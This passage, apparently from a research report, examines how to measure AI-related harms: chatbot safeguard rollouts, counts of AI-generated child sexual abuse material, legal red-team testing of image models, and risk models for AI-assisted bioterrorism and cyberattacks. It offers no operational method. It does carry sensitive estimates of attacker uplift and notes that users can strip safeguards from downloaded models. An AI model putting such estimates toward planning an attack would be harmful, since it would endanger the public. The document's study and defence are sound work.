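Even a well-timed ban with a good comparison country can give a misleading estimate if some users evade it or move to a similar service. In the invented example, suppose 40% of users did so and their risk did not change. The fall of 5 per 100,000 would then come entirely from the other 60%, whose own rate would have fallen by 5/0.6, or about 8.3 per 100,000. Evasion on this scale is plausible. PhillyVoice's *Can social media bans protect young people's mental health?* (2026) reports that children in Australia are finding ways around the country's social media ban.

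Dividing by 0.6 is valid only if the closure affects people by stopping their use and in no other way. Distress at the loss violates that condition. If ending use prevented 8 cases per 100,000 but the shock of losing a companion caused 3, the estimate would still be −5, which would understate the harm from use. Longer follow-up can help if the shock fades. Do and colleagues found that expressions of stress jumped when a companion changed and then appeared to decline.

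Publicity can hide an effect almost completely. If news about the closure made doctors 10% more likely to record self-harm in that country, the rate of 44 would be recorded as 48.4, and the estimate would shrink from −5 to −0.6.

Random variation is often the largest problem when outcomes are rare. With a million people in each country, the example's rates represent 500, 440, 480 and 470 cases. The 95% interval around the estimate of −5 runs from about −13.5 to +3.5, so researchers could not tell whether the closure helped. They would need about 6 million people in each country for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only a tenth of the population used the service and the fall of 5 applied only to them, the national rate would fall by 0.5, and the same chance of detection would require about 600 million people in each country.

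Fortune (2025) reports that Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours a day and then planned to end their open-ended chats by 25 November 2025. Researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm among 16- and 17-year-olds with those among 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept access. However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that young people could easily sign up with a false age. Also, because the limits were gradual, there was no single date when exposure ended.

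The direction of the effect is uncertain too. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethicist warns that the cut-off itself might lead some children to self-harm. Some users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described the restrictions as the loss of a way to cope and asked for time to adjust.

Researchers would also need to follow everyone who had access before the change. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a teenager who left Character.AI when an earlier update blocked even hugs. A study of only the remaining users would miss such people, and therefore much of the safeguard's effect.

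### Why open-weight releases are harder to study

When a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, people in every country gain access on the same day, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. The developer cannot later withdraw the model to see whether harm falls, and nobody has a full record of who uses it. Harm may also build up slowly as people learn to modify the model, so there may be no sudden change to detect.

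*Generative AI and Two-Tiered Online Mental Health Communities* (2026) deals with a smaller version of this problem. A Chinese counselling site introduced an AI agent to all its counsellors at once, so the study compares them with counsellors on another site and with their own activity a year earlier. Neither comparison works well for an open-weight release. Users of other sites can download the model too, and a comparison with the previous year would include the effects of every other model released since.

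Another option is to compare outcomes instead of people. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examines whether people began to say words that ChatGPT favours. It uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect those other words. A study of crime could similarly compare a kind of fraud that a model makes easier with a kind that it does not. But if criminals switched from the second kind to the first, the comparison would exaggerate the harm, because each switch would raise one and lower the other.

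### What companies could supply

Companies can create much better comparisons by introducing changes in stages. Change.org, a petition site, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compares those countries with Australia, using launch dates that the company confirmed. The same design would suit a safeguard.

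Suppose a company changes how its chatbot responds to suicidal users in one region in January, in a second in March and in a third in May. The later regions serve as comparisons until the change reaches them, and an unrelated cause is unlikely to follow the same schedule across all three. Regions that have already changed make poor comparisons. If self-harm is still falling in the first region in March, subtracting that fall from the second region's would understate the benefit.

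Such studies would require companies to publish the date of each change, the countries, age groups and versions it covered, and the number of people it affected. Companies would also need to report how much the chatbot's replies changed, since a safeguard that rarely activates can't have much effect. Health records could supply the outcomes for both users and non-users.

New laws may change chatbots at different times in different places without companies' cooperation. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills in American states that year, 16 of which became law. These laws will be less useful as natural experiments if companies apply the strictest rules nationwide, or if states legislate because harm is already rising there.

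Privacy is a reasonable objection to sharing more detailed data. Linking each person's conversations to medical records would give the most precise estimates, but people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. One user told Yuan and colleagues that he did not want anything "traceable". Weekly totals by region would be enough for many studies and reveal much less, although a count of one suicide in a small region could still identify the person. Public posts raise the same concern, and Do and colleagues reported only group totals because people who write in a grief forum may not expect researchers to read their posts.

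Delaying a safeguard to create a comparison group is harder to defend. If a company has good evidence that a change prevents suicides, the company should introduce it everywhere as soon as possible. But if engineers need to introduce it in stages anyway, recording the dates puts nobody at additional risk, and choosing the order at random would turn the rollout into a trial. Introducing an untested change everywhere at once is also risky, because if the change is harmful, as removing an AI companion can be, it reaches every user before anyone finds out.

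## AI-generated sexual abuse material

Companies can change the chatbots they host, but they have little control over how people use image generators they have downloaded. Researchers who study AI-generated sexual images therefore rely mostly on hotline counts, crime records and studies of convicted offenders. Making or sharing a sexual image of a real child, or of an adult who has not agreed to it, wrongs the person depicted whatever happens next, so researchers don't need to study the consequences to count it as a harm. The other harms under debate depend on claims about cause and effect, and testing each claim requires a different comparison.

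| Claimed harm | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Violation of the person depicted | The image exists and depicts a real child, or an adult who did not consent. |
| Blackmail | The offender would have done less damage without a generated image. |
| Renewed distress | Victims of past abuse are worse off than if only the original images were in circulation. |
| Diverted police work | Investigators would have spent the time on cases where they could have helped a child. |
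| Contact offending | People with access to generated material commit more sexual offences in person than they would have without it. |

AI-generated sexual abuse images of real people violate the people depicted, even if the evidence that such images lead to later offending is weak. That evidence matters more for images that depict nobody real. The boundary between the two kinds is blurred, because generated images often draw on real children's faces or bodies, sometimes only through a model's training data. This is according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed.

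### A million reports from one company

In the United States, technology companies must report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About three-quarters of the 22-fold increase from 2024 to 2025 came from Amazon, which did not report any AI-generated images.

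Amazon scanned data from the public web for known abuse material before training its models on it, and reported every possible match to NCMEC. NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked it for new AI-generated images, but also for text requests and for old images in training data. When NCMEC announced 485,000 AI-linked reports for the first half of 2025, 380,000 of them from Amazon, newspapers described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the press release for a Senate bill repeated the claim. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, until Bloomberg asked Amazon what the reports were.

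Amazon (2026) wrote in a letter to the chairman of the Senate's judiciary committee that human reviewers had since checked all 1,098,047 of its reports and found that 99.60% were false positives. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much. It confirmed 4,376 reports and retracted the rest. Even Pfefferkorn's initial reading of the reports, as matches with known images of real victims, was therefore too generous.

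NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the AI-linked reports for 2025. All the figures except Amazon's are minimums.

| Subject of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| Users altering existing abuse files with AI tools | 145,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to say how | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Abuse material in other training data | 12,000 |
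| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

These categories add up to about 1.43 million, which leaves some 70,000 reports unexplained. Without Amazon, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain for 2025, 6 to 11 times the comparable figure for 2024, depending on how many of Amazon's 31,000 reports that year NCMEC had counted as AI-linked. AI-linked reports therefore increased greatly, though much less than the headline figure suggests.

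Reports can increase even when the number of images does not. A company whose filters block more attempts to generate abuse material could file more reports while its model produces fewer images. Reports can also increase because the law changes. Companies filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, mainly because Congress had made such reports compulsory in between. NCMEC treats this rise as a more realistic view of existing trafficking, not as a twelvefold increase in the crime.

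The number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of victims, because one report can contain many files and many reports can contain the same file. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, only 48% of the images that companies submitted in 2025 were unique, and images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Since 2023, NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material and has identified more than 275 victims in such material. The true number of victims is probably higher, because many children in these files remain unidentified. Nobody can calculate it from the number of files, since some files depict no real child and others depict the same child repeatedly.

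NCMEC attributes 182,000 reports to offenders making, possessing or trying to make AI-generated material, and about four-fifths of these (145,000) involve users altering existing files. The figures are strong evidence that much of this activity wrongs children who have already been abused. It is harder to show how much distress it adds. NCMEC has heard from many harmed children and families, but researchers cannot use their accounts to separate the effect of the new images from that of the originals. Researchers could compare victims whose images have been altered with victims whose images have only been recirculated. However, victims often learn about new images only when someone tells them, and the news itself may cause distress.

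The claim that generated images divert police work is plausible, but the best-documented diversion came from a faulty Amazon scan. Its false positives made up about 5% of all the reports NCMEC received in 2025. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. The actual time was probably lower, because Amazon did not include the files, so there was little to review. Realistic generated images could waste more time if investigators search for a child who does not exist. Measuring that would require police to record how long they spend on such cases and which other cases they delay as a result.

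### What the IWF's analysts find

The IWF's figures are closer to a count of images, because its analysts look at the material and judge whether it is illegal. In 2025 they confirmed 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated imagery, up from 193 in 2024. That was about 0.16% of the 311,610 reports of child abuse material the IWF confirmed that year, a total given in a British government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The share was much larger for video, with analysts finding 3,443 AI-generated videos, about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos counted in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*.

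The number of AI-generated videos rose more than 260-fold, from only 13 in 2024. But the combined number of AI-generated images and videos rose by only about 15%, from roughly 7,000 to 8,029, because the number of still images fell by about a third. The IWF's analysts have the impression that offenders moved from stills to video as better video models appeared, although the IWF does not record this. The IWF also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

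*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated stills in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That pace is nearly three times that of 2025, but 2025 was an unusually low year for stills. Compared with the roughly 7,000 found in 2024, the pace in early 2026 was about 80% higher, which is still a large increase.

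These numbers do not measure how many children are depicted because, as IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* points out, some people generate large sets of images of the same child. They also do not measure how much material exists, since analysts see only what they find or receive. To measure a trend more reliably, analysts could search a fixed sample of sites in the same way every month and record their other discoveries separately.

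### Victims who report and victims who do not

Surveys can include people who never contact a hotline. In 2024 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share fake sexual images of them. The American charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report, and about 1 in 17 said they had been victims of fake nudes.

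Such surveys miss people who do not know that an image of them exists, which makes the estimates too low. Careless answers make them too high, which matters more when the true rate is small. If 1% of unaffected respondents ticked the wrong box, a true rate of 1.2% would appear as about 2.2%, and nearly half of the reported cases would be false. Researchers can reduce this error by asking follow-up questions about what happened. A survey should also ask about real intimate images shared without consent. Otherwise researchers cannot tell whether AI has created new victims or whether offenders have switched from real images to AI-generated ones, or the reverse.

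In Britain, children can ask a service called Report Remove to block sexual images of themselves. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) says the service received 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, about a fifth of all its reports that year. It received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026. Analysts judged that 268 of these involved illegal material, compared with 221 of the 397 in 2025.

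These children wanted help with a real problem, so their reports are good evidence that the harm occurs. They are much weaker evidence of how fast it is growing. The service has let children mark images as fake only since 2025, and more of them may have heard of it since then. The category also includes images edited without AI, and a child may not know how someone made an image.

Blackmail is common, but published figures rarely show how much of it involves AI. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, 37% more than a year earlier. It knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after becoming victims of this crime. Typically the offender poses as someone else online, persuades a boy to send a real sexual image, and then demands money. With a generated image, the offender could threaten someone who never sent anything. According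 to the British government's factsheet, offenders already use AI images to blackmail children.

The overall rise in blackmail is poor evidence of AI's effect, because blackmailers' existing method works without AI. Boys account for 95% of the reports in IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, whereas Pandey reports that girls appeared in 98% of the AI-generated images for which the IWF recorded age and sex. The two problems may therefore overlap less than their simultaneous growth suggests. Report Remove could help settle this by publishing how many of its blackmail cases involve an image the child believes is fake.

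### Escalation or substitution

The hardest question is whether AI-generated child abuse material makes people more likely to abuse children in person. The IWF says that viewing it can increase the risk that someone goes on to do so, and the British government says that it normalises abuse. On this view, repeated viewing strengthens a sexual interest and weakens inhibitions, and offenders encourage each other on forums. The opposing view is that some people use images instead of offending in person, much as some potential offenders watched violent films instead of going to bars. Generated images could also, on this view, reduce demand for new images of real abuse. The material could make some people more likely to offend and others less likely, and the net effect could differ between countries.

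The main evidence for substitution comes from national crime records. Pornography was illegal in communist Czechoslovakia and became widely available after the regime fell in 1989. In the Czech Republic, reported child sexual abuse then decreased significantly, and reported rapes stayed about the same. Murders and other crimes unrelated to sex increased, so the fall in child abuse was not part of a general fall in crime. Possessing child pornography was also legal there for a long period, as it had been in Denmark and Japan, where reported child abuse fell too. Croatia, Finland and Hong Kong also had no general rise in sex crimes as pornography became more available.

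This makes it unlikely that legal pornography causes a very large increase in sexual offending. It is much weaker evidence that pornography prevents offences, because the end of communism changed almost everything else at the same time, including the police. As with incident databases, a change in reporting could bias the trend in either direction. For example, the fall would be exaggerated if victims became less willing to go to the police. National figures also cannot show whether the people who stopped offending, or never started, were the ones using pornography.

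Nearly all studies of offenders begin with people the police have caught. *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined studies of men caught for online sexual offences, mostly involving child abuse images. In 21 samples with 4,464 men, about 12% had an officially recorded contact offence by the time they were caught. In six samples with 523 men who answered questions about their past, about 55% admitted one.

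The gap between 12% and 55% shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Official records underestimate the rate because police never learn of most sexual offences. Self-reports include some of those hidden offences, but the men who answered may not be typical. Some may conceal offences for fear of prosecution, while men in treatment may be under pressure to disclose more.

Arrest data probably exaggerate the link between viewing abuse images and committing contact offences. Suppose that 10,000 people view abuse images and that 500 of them (5%) have also committed contact offences. Police catch 20% of those 500, often because a victim comes forward, but only 2% of the other 9,500. They therefore arrest 100 contact offenders and 190 others, so 34% of those arrested have committed contact offences, nearly seven times the true rate. Police who give priority to suspects living with children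 would create a similar bias. Past offences also do not show which behaviour came first. *Variables Influencing the Case Prioritisation of Men Convicted of Internet Child Abuse* leaves open whether men progress from images to contact offences or the other way round.

Follow-up studies at least establish the order of events. Seto and colleagues combined nine samples totalling 2,630 online offenders, who were followed for 1.5 to 6 years. About 4.6% committed a new sexual offence that came to official notice, including 2.0% (about 50 men) who committed a contact offence. These rates are low, and Public Safety Canada's *Internet Sexual Offenders* concludes that many such men pose very little risk of a contact offence.

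The true reoffending rate must be higher than the recorded one. If police detected only a quarter of the men who committed new contact offences, a recorded rate of 2.0% would mean a true rate of 8%. Punishment, treatment and supervision may also have prevented offences, so the figure could understate the risk among people who have not been caught. But people who are arrested may have been more dangerous to begin with, in which case the figure would overstate the risk among ordinary viewers. *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 samples with 25,978 people, about ten times as many as the earlier follow-ups. The larger sample reduces the effect of chance but still leaves out undetected offences.

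An anonymous survey can reach people the police have not caught. The Finnish charity Protect Children advertised one on dark-web search engines to people looking for abuse material. Among 1,546 respondents, 42% said they had sought contact with a child online after viewing such material, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that images satisfy everyone who uses them. But respondents chose to take part, so the figure could be too high for viewers in general if people worried about their own behaviour were more likely to answer, or too low if the most dangerous people avoided the survey. Some answers may also be untrue. The survey doesn't show that viewing the images led people to seek contact, since they might have done so anyway.

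None of these figures measures the effect of images, because none compares viewers with similar people who had no access to them. The obvious confounder is a sexual interest in children. A review by the US Justice Department's SMART Office describes a robust link between this interest and the use of abuse images, and the same interest can motivate contact offences. It is a much stronger confounder than most in research on chatbots and depression, because it could plausibly make both behaviours many times more likely. Opportunity also matters, and *Online Child Pornography Offenders are Different* (Babchishin, Hanson and VanZuylen, 2014) found that men who had committed contact offences were more likely to have access to children than men who had only viewed images.

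No study described here examines AI-generated material separately. The Czech records and the 2011 meta-analysis predate modern image generators, and the newer meta-analysis concerns child abuse material in general. Generated material could be more harmful than the material studied, because it can depict a child the viewer knows and might increase the danger to that child. It could also be less harmful, if it replaces images whose production requires new abuse. The current evidence is too weak to say with confidence that generated images lead to contact offending or that they prevent it.

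A better study would recruit people with a sexual interest in children before any arrest, for example through a confidential prevention service. It would record their access to children and past behaviour, then compare those who later used generated material with those who did not. The service would have to tell participants in advance which disclosures it must pass to the police, which would discourage some of the people researchers most need to include. Police could also record whether a suspect had only AI-generated material, only other material or both, though studying only people who were arrested would still bias the results.

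### Testing models without breaking the law

Developers can test whether a model gives dangerous biological advice, but testing whether it will produce child abuse images can itself create illegal material. In Britain, making or possessing such an image is a crime even if AI produced it and the purpose was to improve safety. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that this liability has prevented developers from testing their models this way. According to a memorandum to the UK Parliament, developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

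The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. Charities and technology companies are among the intended testers. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, the responsible minister, Hanson (2025), says the scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent.

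The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWF, only some of the Act's provisions came into force in June. The testing scheme is voluntary for developers, and the IWF objects that no law requires companies to test their models before release or to share the results.

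Authorised tests could measure how often a safeguard fails, but they could miss rare failures. If testers made 300 independent attempts and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100,000 similar attempts by real users would produce about 1,000 illegal images. Offenders may also try harder than testers, and people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

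If testers published the date and model version for each result, researchers could check whether hotlines found fewer images made with a particular model after its safeguards improved. As with chatbot bans, the researchers would have to account for people who switched to another model.

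## Risk models and expert forecasts for events not yet seen

No one has carried out a mass-casualty attack with AI's help, so researchers cannot measure this harm even imperfectly, as they can when they count abuse images or survey chatbot users. Evaluators instead divide an imagined attack into steps, estimate a number for each step, and multiply the numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the nuclear industry. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the chances of smaller failures that engineers could observe.

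### With and without AI

The simplest version has three inputs:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose that without AI there are two attempted attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success. That gives 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years on average. Now suppose AI raises the number of attempts to three a year and triples the chance of success to 3%. There are then 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 successes a year, or one about every 11 years. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 200 to 900 a year, although most years would have no deaths and a rare one would have 10,000.

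A few years without an attack cannot show which rate is right. If attacks occur independently at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^(−4*r*). Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with no attacks at 95% confidence, which is *r* = 3.0/4, or 0.75 attacks a year.

| Successful attacks per year | Chance of none in four years |
|---|---|
| 0.02 (without AI) | 92% |
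| 0.09 (with AI) | 70% |
| 0.75 | 5% |

A record with no attacks is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one, so it is very weak evidence that AI has added no risk. Ruling out a rate of 0.09 attacks a year would take about 33 years without an attack, and by then both AI and the attackers would have changed. Records of failed attempts would help a little. We would expect about 8 attempts in four years without AI and 12 with it, but chance could easily produce that difference, and attackers hide their failures.

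### A model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied the method to epidemics started deliberately by one person or a group of up to five. Righetti asked how much the risk would rise if AI passed two thresholds. The first was enabling an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates in a trial to recreate a virus as complex as influenza. The second was helping people write attack plans that a panel of experts judged satisfactory.

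The table shows three of the model's six inputs. Where AI changes an input, the second figure is the estimate with AI.

| Input | PhD biologists | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Capable people who would try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

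The other inputs are the chance of overcoming practical obstacles such as the police, the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic (about 20%), and the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million). Righetti considers the evidence good for the number of people and the death toll, which come from education statistics and past pandemics, but poor for laboratory success, willingness to attack, and the chance of an epidemic.

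In the model, the annual chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% ranges for the chance are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the work. Their own median estimate of the chance was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

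Multiplying down the columns shows where the increase in risk comes from. PhD biologists account for more than half of the risk without AI, but science graduates account for more than half with AI because there are so many of them. The result also depends on the assumption that capable people without PhDs become twice as willing to try, for which there is little direct evidence. Without that assumption, the increase in risk would be about half as large.

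The model does not predict that AI will pass the thresholds. The Active Site trial, which used easier tasks, was too small to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points.

### What forecasters expected

Evaluators can also skip the steps and ask people for the overall risk. The largest such exercise is the 2025 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimates depended on what AI could do:

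- **Baseline:** 0.3%
- **AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting:** 1.5%
- **AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus:** 1.25%
- **The same, with safeguards:** 0.4%

In the last scenario, developers would not offer their strongest models for download and would make them harder to trick, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. These estimates are informed opinion, since nobody has measured the safeguards' effect on epidemics.

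Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their forecast for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5%.

After o3 had passed the test, the institute asked a similar question of a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and the median was again 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The comparison between the panels is rough because they had different members and the definition of an outbreak changed slightly. Still, people's forecasts of how they would react to a test result may be a poor guide to what they believe once they see it.

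The second panel also predicted the results of the Active Site trial. Virologists were the furthest off, expecting 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, while superforecasters expected 16%. The actual figure was 5.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it. So they expect a fivefold improvement in laboratory success to roughly double the risk of an outbreak, presumably because most of the other obstacles would remain.

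### Models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common enough to supply real data for some steps in a risk model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology has no comparable database of attacks, so biology experts must reason about events that have never occurred.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. They estimated the harm from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They took baseline figures from case studies and reports on known attackers, then estimated how each figure would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks on two hacking tests.

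The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, because even that required about 50 estimates from each of them. For the full set of scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five invented experts.

In those simulated estimates, AI available in 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single input explained most of the increase. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another part of the fall is an artefact of the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some rare but very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

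In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. The seven increases therefore indicate direction reasonably well but size poorly, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the work, the modellers said the work's main limitation was probably that it relied on only two tests.

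*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, July 2026) presents a narrower model, covering programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It multiplies each type of attacker's capability, willingness and likely damage. In its AI scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could write the powerful attack code that such worms need after three months' work. Expected damage from the first major worm then rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters directly about the overall risk, the answers implied a three- to fivefold increase.

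A natural experiment gives some support to the model's main assumption, that a shortage of this code holds attackers back. In April 2017 a group leaked attack code developed by America's National Security Agency. Within two months, others had used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. But states have been behind the recent major worms, so the leak is weaker evidence about independent hackers. The best evidence about them is that individuals regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack.

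The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model was much better at writing such code in 2026. Forecasters have expected AI's abilities at a computer to arrive later than they did, and have overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Anyone correcting a risk model for these errors would need to adjust the inputs for computer tasks and laboratory help in opposite directions.

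### Objections and replies

Multiplying guesses can produce a number that looks like a measurement. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom build these models, report that experts at their workshop feared a false sense of accuracy when detailed models rest on thin evidence. Halstead and Righetti accept this danger but argue that the main alternative is intuition, which is also biased and is harder to check. They give wide ranges and ask readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. In their earlier paper on method, Murray and colleagues add that events can contradict a forecast of tenfold damage but hardly ever a forecast of "significant" damage. This argument is good for common cyberattacks but much weaker for mass-casualty attacks, because decades could pass before events contradicted a forecast.

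Comparisons from these models are more reliable than totals. If Righetti's estimates of how many people are willing to attack are all ten times too high, correcting them cuts the risk tenfold both with and without AI, so AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. An error in the estimated effect of AI would change that multiplier.

Multiplying the average probability of each step also gives the wrong answer when the steps depend on each other. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers have, on average, a 50% chance at each. If the steps were independent, 0.5⁵ or about 3% of attacks would succeed. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, while the rest pass each step 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed, because attackers who pass one step are likely to pass the others. Jackson and colleagues say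 that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justifiable.

To deal with this, Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of passing each step given success at the one before. In the example, the correct answer for the second step would be 82%. The method works if experts can make that adjustment in their heads. It still treats each step as pass or fail, so it misses cases such as a careless break-in that succeeds but makes later detection more likely. Halstead and Righetti prefer few inputs, which leaves fewer dependencies to get wrong. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45.

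Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Halstead and Righetti gave their respondents a draft of the report before asking for estimates, and Righetti's reviewers also commented on a finished model. Agreement between these people and the modellers is therefore less reassuring than agreement between people who had worked separately. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with the experts who checked their baselines. They suggest that several experts build their own models and then compare them, which would cost more. In the ransomware study, each expert gave a lowest and highest plausible value as well as a best guess, discussed the answers with the others, and then revised them alone. This can reduce overconfidence, but it does not remove the influence of the baseline figures everyone received.

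Finally, attackers and defenders adapt. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt victims' data as well as steal it, but now increasingly just steals it. They leave new defences out of their models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) made the same assumption in an earlier model. Leaving out new defences and assuming no safeguards both raise the estimates, while leaving out kinds of attack that nobody has thought of lowers the estimate of total risk. The modellers propose revising the models often, though participants in the workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

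### Whether hands-on skill still stops attackers

Much of the disagreement about biological risk concerns one input, the share of novices who could do the laboratory work. Sceptics argue that this work requires tacit knowledge, which a chatbot cannot easily pass on.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence then available, including the early trials that compared AI with the internet and found no statistically significant improvement in people's written plans. They argued that information is only an early step because an attacker still needs specialist training, equipment and materials, and cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk and asked researchers to analyse the whole chain from an attacker's intention to the release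 of a biological agent.

Righetti's model, published a year later, is one attempt at such an analysis. It estimates that 89,000 people could carry out the technical work without AI, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. The sceptics' figure of 30,000 falls within that range. The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly AI could increase the number of people with the skills than about how many have them now.

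In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio and their colleagues argued against relying on inexperience as a defence. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They say the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. As evidence that these are widespread, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living systems.

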